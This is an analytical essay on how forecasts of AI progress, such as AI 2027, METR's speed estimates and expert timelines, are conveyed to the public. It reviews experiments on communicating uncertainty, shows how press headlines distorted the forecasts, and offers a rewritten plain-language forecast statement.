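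| Format | Found the most likely value | Read a probability correctly | How much uncertainty the chart seemed to show, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 80% | None to read | 2.2 |
| Dot plot | 78% | None to read | 2.2 |
| Fan chart | 79% | 50% | 2.7 |
| Line with a 99% range | 81% | 17% | 2.7 |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 42% | 2.6 |
| Speedometer | 86% | 42% | 2.5 |

Nearly everyone who could find the central forecast in one format could find it in the others, so adding the uncertainty didn't hide the main message. People shown the line with a range did badly on questions about probabilities, partly because the researchers marked as wrong some answers they considered understandable.

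The result for the dot plot is the most relevant to AI forecasts. The dots show how much forecasters disagree, which can be very different from how unsure each of them is. The public thought the dot plot showed no more uncertainty than a single line with nothing around it, and some experts made the same mistake. More than three-quarters of the public also gave a definite probability for an outcome when shown the dot plot or the single line, although neither contained information about probabilities. Nearly all the experts realised that they couldn't tell how likely the outcome was.

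A chart of AI forecasters' median dates could lead readers to make the same mistake. A reader who saw only the three medians that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025, without the much wider ranges around them, would conclude that the date was nearly settled. On a chart of all current forecasts, the medians would run from 2027 to the middle of the century. A reader might then see a great deal of doubt, or might decide that nobody knows anything and stop reading.

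Other researchers have tested the opposite message, that experts agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) involved 10,527 people recruited online. Telling them how widely scientists agree that people are causing climate change substantially corrected their perception of scientific opinion, by nearly half a standard deviation, but raised their own belief in climate change only slightly.

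The two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* tested the effect of telling people that scientists agreed about AI. The message raised support for AI research indirectly, by making people think scientists agreed more, which made them more favourable and more hopeful. The effect through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists work well together.

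Experts don't agree on when AI research will be automated, so nobody can honestly tell the public that they do. The climate message worked because people had underestimated how much scientists agree. Reporting disagreement among AI experts won't necessarily have the opposite effect, because readers who already assume these experts disagree would learn little from it.

Experts can also agree on one part of a question and disagree on another, as Field and colleagues found when they interviewed researchers. Saying only that "experts are divided" hides the agreement.

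### AI dates and AI warnings as test material

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment using forecast dates for AI, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would take their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

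People who read an earlier forecast date were generally no more worried about losing their jobs than people who read a later one, and no more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment slightly but didn't change support for any policy. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, and the researchers suggest that it may have seemed more believable than the others.

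That explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't measure how much people believed the forecasts. The result also doesn't mean that the 2060 forecast frightened people more than the 2026 forecast did. One group can differ significantly from the people who read nothing while another falls just short of significance, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other.

The experiment was large enough to rule out big effects, but it could have missed small ones. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and a comparison of two groups would usually detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range had a negative effect of 0.15, and an experiment of this size might miss an effect like that.

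AI has advanced a great deal since March 2024, and a warning about 2026 might have more effect on people who now use AI at work. The experiment also presented each date as a single year, so it measured how people react to an early date but not how they react to a range of dates or to experts who disagree.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which people remained very concerned about AI's present problems even after reading warnings of catastrophe. More than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom took part, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. The results don't support some people's worry that dramatic forecasts distract the public from the harm AI is already doing, though an experiment can't reproduce years of headlines.

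Warning of catastrophe may still be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. The risk of human extinction came last in every demographic group. One reason offered is "exponential growth bias", the tendency to underestimate how much something will grow if it keeps doubling. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years. Someone who assumes that it gains the same amount every four months as it did in the first four would expect it to grow only tenfold. Todd, whose job includes forecasting, made a milder form of this mistake with low test scores.

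Newcomers can change their minds when they hear the arguments at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of the people who knew little about the subject left a discussion at Harvard with a higher estimate of the risk, and none left with a lower one. The only self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them. The sample was small. The reported likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 is what you would get if nine people all moved in the same direction, compared with each being equally likely to move up or down. If the researchers calculated it that way, there were about 15 newcomers. A survey before and after an event also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

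The evening of argument also made audience members more confident in their views, including those whose estimates hadn't changed. Anyone who wants the public to understand how much is unknown would have to measure confidence separately, because a survey on the level of risk alone wouldn't detect the change.

A scenario such as *AI 2027* differs from all these messages because it is a chain of events. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance. Adding a sixth step would make it more detailed but less probable. A scenario also shows no range of outcomes, much like the single-line inflation forecast, which half of the British public took to show little uncertainty. If people read scenarios the same way, a vivid one with exact dates will sound far more certain than its writers are.

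### From unemployment figures to AI dates

The mistakes people make in reading forecasts should carry over to AI, because they don't depend on the subject. "Very likely" means different things to different people, whether it refers to heat waves or software. A date given alone hides the forecast's uncertainty, as an inflation figure given alone does, and adding "around" doesn't reveal it. Forecasters of automated AI research can therefore act on these results now.

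The results on trust carry over less well to AI forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the present, which better measurement could in principle remove, from uncertainty about the future. Their experiments covered only the first kind, and they warn that people may struggle more with the second. AI forecasts contain both. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with wide uncertainty, is a claim about the present, like an unemployment figure given with a range. The date when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives also depends on choices that companies and governments haven't made yet.

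Van der Bles and colleagues also distinguish doubt about a number from doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it. They didn't test the second kind, which may be the larger one for AI forecasts. A range of 2027 to 2070 doesn't show what the forecaster's model leaves out, or that its inputs are partly guesses. Someone has to explain that in words, and vague wording reduced trust the most in the experiments. Specific wording might do better, because readers can check a statement like "The model assumes that chips stay plentiful", unlike "there is some uncertainty".

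Trust also depends on the source. Readers of the BBC article rated the government's statisticians, who had nothing to sell, 5.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness. The best-known AI forecasters include a group that campaigns for a pause and companies that are raising money. Readers who suspect a motive may see a wide range as an attempt to avoid being wrong, or a precise date as a sales pitch, so it isn't clear which would reduce trust in a forecaster more.

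A central bank can explain a wrong inflation forecast and recover. Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research can be checked against at most one outcome, but the public does see forecasters revise their dates. In McMahon and colleagues' experiment, the fan chart's benefit was no longer significant once the bank had revised its forecast, which suggests that admitting doubt early will protect AI forecasters only a little.

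The inflation forecasts were also simpler. In the chart test, random shocks were as likely to push inflation up as down, so the most likely value was also the median. A forecast of when AI research will be automated can have 2027 as its most likely year and 2030 as its median. Most of the public could find one central value on a chart, but this doesn't show that they could make sense of two.

The second simplification is that McMahon and colleagues left conditional forecasts, those that depend on an assumption, for later work. Many prominent AI forecasts are of this kind. "2027 if nobody slows down" could easily reach the public as "2027". Experiments on medians and ranges can't show whether readers notice the condition, remember it a week later, or take it into account when a government announces a slowdown.

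Researchers could test all of this directly by showing different groups of people the same AI forecast as a single date, a median with a range, a set of dots or a short story, and asking what they thought the chance was for each year. A few months later, they could show the same people the forecaster's revision and ask again. They would need about 700 people for each version to detect an effect as small as the one van der Bles and colleagues found for ranges. The total of 2,800 is fewer than the number of people who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

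## How the forecasts reached the public, with a worked rewrite

People in the experiments read short texts that researchers had written carefully, but most of the public sees a forecast of automated AI research as a title or headline that somebody has shortened, often by cutting the range, the condition or the name of the event. The forecasts have reached the public in at least five ways: a story with a year in its title, press reports that the year had moved, headlines about a sudden speed-up, a report for governments, and a website where readers can run the forecasters' model themselves.

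### A year in the title

The AI 2027 team put the year in the title and the forecast ranges in a supplement, so someone who read only the title would expect something enormous to happen in 2027. *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), on the Romanian news site HotNews, presented the title as the forecast. It reported that Kokotajlo's team had named "AI 2027" as the year in which AI would write code fully autonomously, though it added that the team had called the scenario only one possibility.

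People can also attach the year to the wrong event. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of an article in The Guardian. In January 2026, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article on a personal blog, wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. The AI in the scenario doesn't reach superintelligence until about the start of 2028, and in the other ending people slow it down. The April 2027 date may combine the year in the scenario's title with the month the scenario came out, April 2025.

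The title attracted attention that a table of 80% ranges probably wouldn't have. The US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview a month after publication, Antena 3 reports. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience and a well-known critic of AI forecasts, dismissed it as fiction. That is partly fair, since it is a story, but readers of the main text couldn't easily tell which parts the writers thought likely and which they had made up to keep the plot moving.

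### An expert "delays" the end of the world

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published its new model, which gave later dates. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's article about it under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article based the delay partly on a post on X by Kokotajlo. He wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, that his team's timelines had been "longer than 2027 when we published", and that they were now "a bit longer still".

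Kokotajlo was writing about when AI would reach certain abilities. The new forecast gave no date for AI destroying humanity, as the coverage mentioned further down. The verb "delays" also makes it sound as if a forecaster controls the timetable.

Press coverage also made the change look larger. Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts had moved two years, from 2028 to around 2030, but The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. Most of the articles also gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, so a reader who compared it with the year in the title *AI 2027* would infer a seven-year delay.

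The reported delay came from the project itself, which had announced that its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Antena 3 included two important qualifications, that 2027 had been only the most likely year and that other members of the team had forecast later dates. Its headline, which translates as "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon", left out both. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) sounded just as reassuring.

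The model's dates moved later largely because of a new assumption about how much AI helps programmers before it can do all the coding, and none of the articles explained this. Antena 3 and HotNews instead quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, who expects the enormous inertia of the real world to delay a complete change in society. That inertia has little bearing on how fast AI companies automate their own research. Readers who felt relieved in January had little reason to, and by November the team's dates were back in 2027.

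The Independent's headline also left out a condition. The warning about the "last technology humanity ever builds" came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who told the paper that he doesn't agree with the AI 2027 timeline. He said this could happen if people don't work out how to make AI safe, and called its likelihood an open question. The headline's words "expert warns in 'doom timeline'" also made his warning look like part of the AI 2027 forecast.

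### Twice as fast, as soon as next year

In November the AI Futures Project oversimplified its own forecast in a title. Lifland and colleagues called their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the forecast in the text was that a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely arrive at some point in 2027 (assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown)". The title refers to an intelligence explosion, which might not follow the arrival of such a researcher. It also replaces "likely" with "will happen" and omits the condition. Even in the text, the forecast is in bold but the condition is not.

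Nine days later the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), with a headline in which experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The phrase "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range. The headline would be equally true whether the experts put the chance of arrival next year at 5% or 95%.

News coverage preserved METR's finding about Anthropic better, but unevenly. KSL and ETV Bharat ran the same story, which opens with Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". KSL's version omits the range from 1.3 to 3. It keeps the description of the assessment as "peppered with caveats", the warning that the finding might hold only for well-specified tasks, and a remark by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is helping. Its readers therefore got vague caveats without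 the numbers, the combination that reduced trust most in the experiments with official statistics.

Two smaller errors in KSL's version change the meaning. According to a summary above the story, Anthropic is "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". That would mean its speed is rising twice as quickly, but METR estimated that the speed itself had doubled. KSL also wrote that researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'", when METR had merely seen no evidence of significant ones for the next 12 months and wasn't confident even of that.

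Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) had a more dramatic headline, that Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI and its models now advance at double the speed. But its text gave the range, the 95% interval for the test scores, and METR's lack of confidence about bottlenecks. The Indian Express also gave the interval. The headlines at Infobae and ETV Bharat also contrasted the finding with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Someone who read only those headlines would probably remember an accusation of hypocrisy, which doesn't depend on whether the true figure is 1.3 or 3.

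### Two figures side by side, and a model to play with

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments, was the most careful of the five because it made clear what was being forecast, who gave each figure and that the forecasters disagreed. It reported the odds that six years of AI progress would fit into two, as estimated by two groups in METR's pilot study: 20% from experts in forecasting AI and "only 8%" from superforecasters, whom it described as skilled generalists.

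The next sentence, in which forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" if AI beat human researchers on month-long projects, is harder to follow. The experts were already at 20%, so the 18% can only be the superforecasters' estimate, but a lay reader would have to work that out. Bengio and colleagues call the study a pilot but don't mention that the groups had eight and ten members.

Bengio and colleagues also describe four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They compare each with an example from history. Stalled progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, and accelerating progress would resemble the sequencing of DNA. They give no odds for the scenarios, calling all four plausible and reporting "little expert consensus"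 on which is most likely. Readers who want odds may treat the scenarios as equally likely and conclude that there is a 25% chance of AI matching human remote workers by 2030, though nobody gave that figure.

A printed report also goes out of date quickly. This one came out in February with a forecast that AI had even odds of scoring 55% on the FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September, the best AI had scored 94%.

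The AI Futures Project's website has the opposite strength, because readers can change the model's assumptions and see the date move. This shows them that the dates depend on guesses. But it doesn't help a lay reader choose between guesses, and changing a single setting can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder by about two decades. Some readers will keep the default settings and trust the result too much, and others will conclude that the model can produce any date.

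A version for the public could replace the 33 parameters with two questions. How likely is AI to automate AI research by 2028? If it does, how likely is very fast progress to follow before 2029? Readers could multiply their two answers to get their own forecast and compare it with Kokotajlo's and Erdil's.

| Presentation | The event | Range or odds | Condition | What a lay reader would probably take from it |
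|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Missing from the title | In a supplement | In a supplement | AI takes over in 2027 |
| January 2026 press reports | The end of humanity in headlines, coding in the text | "Around 2030", with a mention of uncertainty | Missing | The danger has receded |
| November 2026 headlines | An explosion, superintelligence or a speed-up | Missing from headlines, in some of the texts | Missing from headlines | It is coming next year |
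| Safety Report | Defined | Odds from two groups; none for the four scenarios | Given for one figure | Experts disagree and anything could happen |
| Interactive model | Defined | Odds for every year | In the team's posts | The date depends on what you assume |

### What the audience already believes

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of US adults and 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August, and 1,334 staff answered an internal survey, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

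| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over 50% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
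| Growth of the US economy in 2030, worked out from the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The figures on scientific studies come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the survey. The two groups agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will change. If staff were more optimistic only because they have seen better models, they should also rate today's AI more highly. But staff have also watched one unreleased model follow another, so they could have learned about the pace of change that way.

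They also have a motive, since Anthropic's value depends on what people expect of AI. Their experience at work also differs. 59% of staff say a suitable task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. *The unseen acceleration* (2025), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, offers another reason: the biggest advances have been in coding agents, which most people never use. Chatbots already answered everyday questions well enough, so ordinary users noticed little.

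The public is not uniformly sceptical. It expects a growth rate of 5.4%, more than double last year's 2.2%. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, gives the 2.2% figure for comparison. But between 19% and 40% of the public, depending on the task, think AI will never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who have never tried it.

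A second poll, of 7,613 adults in September, found that 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up five points from the first. With samples this large, the rise is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that month, which may have contributed.

The coverage of the survey mentions no question asking the public when AI will automate AI research. IT之家 reports that the median Anthropic employee in August expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of building a new AI model by the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project, the best-known forecasters, expected faster change in November, when they thought AI would probably no longer need people in 2027. Todd scored past forecasts and found that the public has so far tended to expect too little.

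A text for general readers therefore has to address both people who think AI will never do a scientist's work and people who think it already does. A date without explanation would seem absurd to the first group and outdated to the second.

### The forecasts in under 200 words

This statement uses only forecasts that were current in early December 2026.

> **AI may do all AI research in 2027, or not until the 2030s or later**
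>
> AI researchers choose ideas, write software and run experiments. As of 5 December 2026, forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do all of that without people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, puts the chance for 2027 at just over 50%, if nobody deliberately slows the work. In August, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected it in about 2030 or 2031. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will improve itself so fast that it beats every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at around 20%. Independent researchers estimated in November that Anthropic, one leading company, was improving its AI 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, probably about twice as fast. The early dates will look more likely if other companies speed up too, and less likely if Anthropic's progress slows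 without anyone deliberately slowing it.

The statement describes the event in plain words before giving any date. "Without people" is a fair summary of both Kokotajlo's milestone and Greenblatt's, though the two aren't identical. The statement avoids "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" because readers picture different things when they see them, and "take over AI research" because some would read no further than "take over". It also leaves out two later dates, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 and Erdil's 2040, because the first covers far more than AI research and the second may too.

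Units need the same care as events. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox explains METR's time horizons to policymakers and sensibly advises them to watch the slope more than the latest point. Starting from a 12-hour horizon that doubles every seven months, he projects that AI will complete week-long tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. Those dates fit a 168-hour week, but METR measures working time. With a 40-hour week, the same trend gives early 2027, 2028 and 2030.

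The rewrite gives the range before the middle estimate because many people stop reading early. Somebody who reads only the headline sees both ends of the range, whereas "as soon as next year" gives only the early end. The rewrite leaves the late end open because a forecaster whose median is 2030 or 2031 thinks there is about an even chance of a later date. The sentence about Anthropic also gives the range, 1.3 to 3, before the middle estimate, "about twice".

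The statement attributes each forecast to a named person, so readers can see that there are separate camps and what each person's position is. Kokotajlo wants a pause and Erdil works for a company that builds AI. Either fact might make readers suspicious, and they are entitled to know both. However, readers may mistake two or three named people for the whole field. The statement also gives Kokotajlo's "just over 50%" instead of his team's "likely", because readers differ widely in how they interpret that word.

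The condition is in the same sentence as the date it applies to, so nobody can quote one without deliberately cutting the other. The AI Futures Project's update put the condition in brackets after the bold type, where an editor could easily drop it. The statement ends with "by itself" because a slowdown chosen by Anthropic's managers or a government wouldn't mean the early forecasts had failed.

Readers can follow the evidence named at the end in ordinary news reports. AI's skill at choosing which ideas to test would be a better sign, but it is hard to measure and harder to explain in a few words. The date is at the top because Kokotajlo changed his forecasts three times in 2026, and a reader who finds one of the January articles now can't tell from it that the team has since moved its dates back to 2027. Greenblatt's forecast has its own month because it is older than METR's finding and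 he may have changed it.

Nobody has tested this text on readers. Its weakest point is probably that it describes two disagreements and gives six or seven numbers, and some people will mix them up.

### Why not 35%?

Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will beat every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives 20%. An editor short of space might average the two and write that experts see a 35% chance, but this would report a figure neither man gave and hide their disagreement.

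The average also depends on which forecasters are included. Adding one at 50% makes it 40%, while adding one at 20% instead makes it 30%. A newspaper could report a ten-point rise in the danger when the only change was which forecasters it had asked.

An average also makes news hard to interpret. Suppose both men give an 80% chance that AI will automate AI research in time, and differ only about whether very fast progress would follow. If AI does automate the research, Kokotajlo's figure rises to about 63% and Erdil's to 25%. Readers who had been following both figures could see that the remaining disagreement is entirely about what happens next. The average would go from 35% to 44% without showing why.

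Someone who trusts both men equally and has to place a single bet should use 35%. But that number depends on trusting them equally, and a newspaper that prints it as the experts' view makes that judgement for its readers without telling them.

### "So nobody knows"

The case against the statement is that people will read "2027, or not until the 2030s or later" as "nobody knows" and stop worrying. A minister who doesn't want to pay for inspectors could quote the statement as a reason to wait for better evidence. The many people who think AI will never match a scientist could treat "or later" as confirmation. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A campaigner might conclude that one clear date would do more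 good, even if it was only the most likely of many.

But a single date also gives people an excuse to wait. The January headlines reported a two-year change in one man's median as a delay to the end of the world, because the public had only ever had one year to compare it with. Someone who had known from the start that the range ran from 2026 to after 2050 would have found little news in the change. A campaigner who promises 2027 will also lose credibility if the year passes quietly, even if the danger is as great as before.

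There is also little evidence that giving an exact date makes people act. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI and jobs, earlier dates generally produced no more support for any policy than later ones. This is the closest test so far, and it suggests that communicators who drop the range lose accuracy and gain very little.

Forecasters do know something, despite the range of their estimates. If they knew nothing, Erdil could as easily have said one in a thousand as one in five. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against both underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may never matter in practice, and they recommend planning for several scenarios. thezvi expects much faster change, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. A minister who reads the whole range can't honestly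 use it to justify doing nothing, because the early end falls within her term of office. She can fairly use it to justify starting with precautions that are cheap, or that would also be useful in 2035.

The objection is still partly right, because some people will hear only the uncertainty. No experiment has tested whether a range of AI dates makes people put off decisions. A writer worried about this could add "Even the lower estimate is one chance in five" after Erdil's figure.
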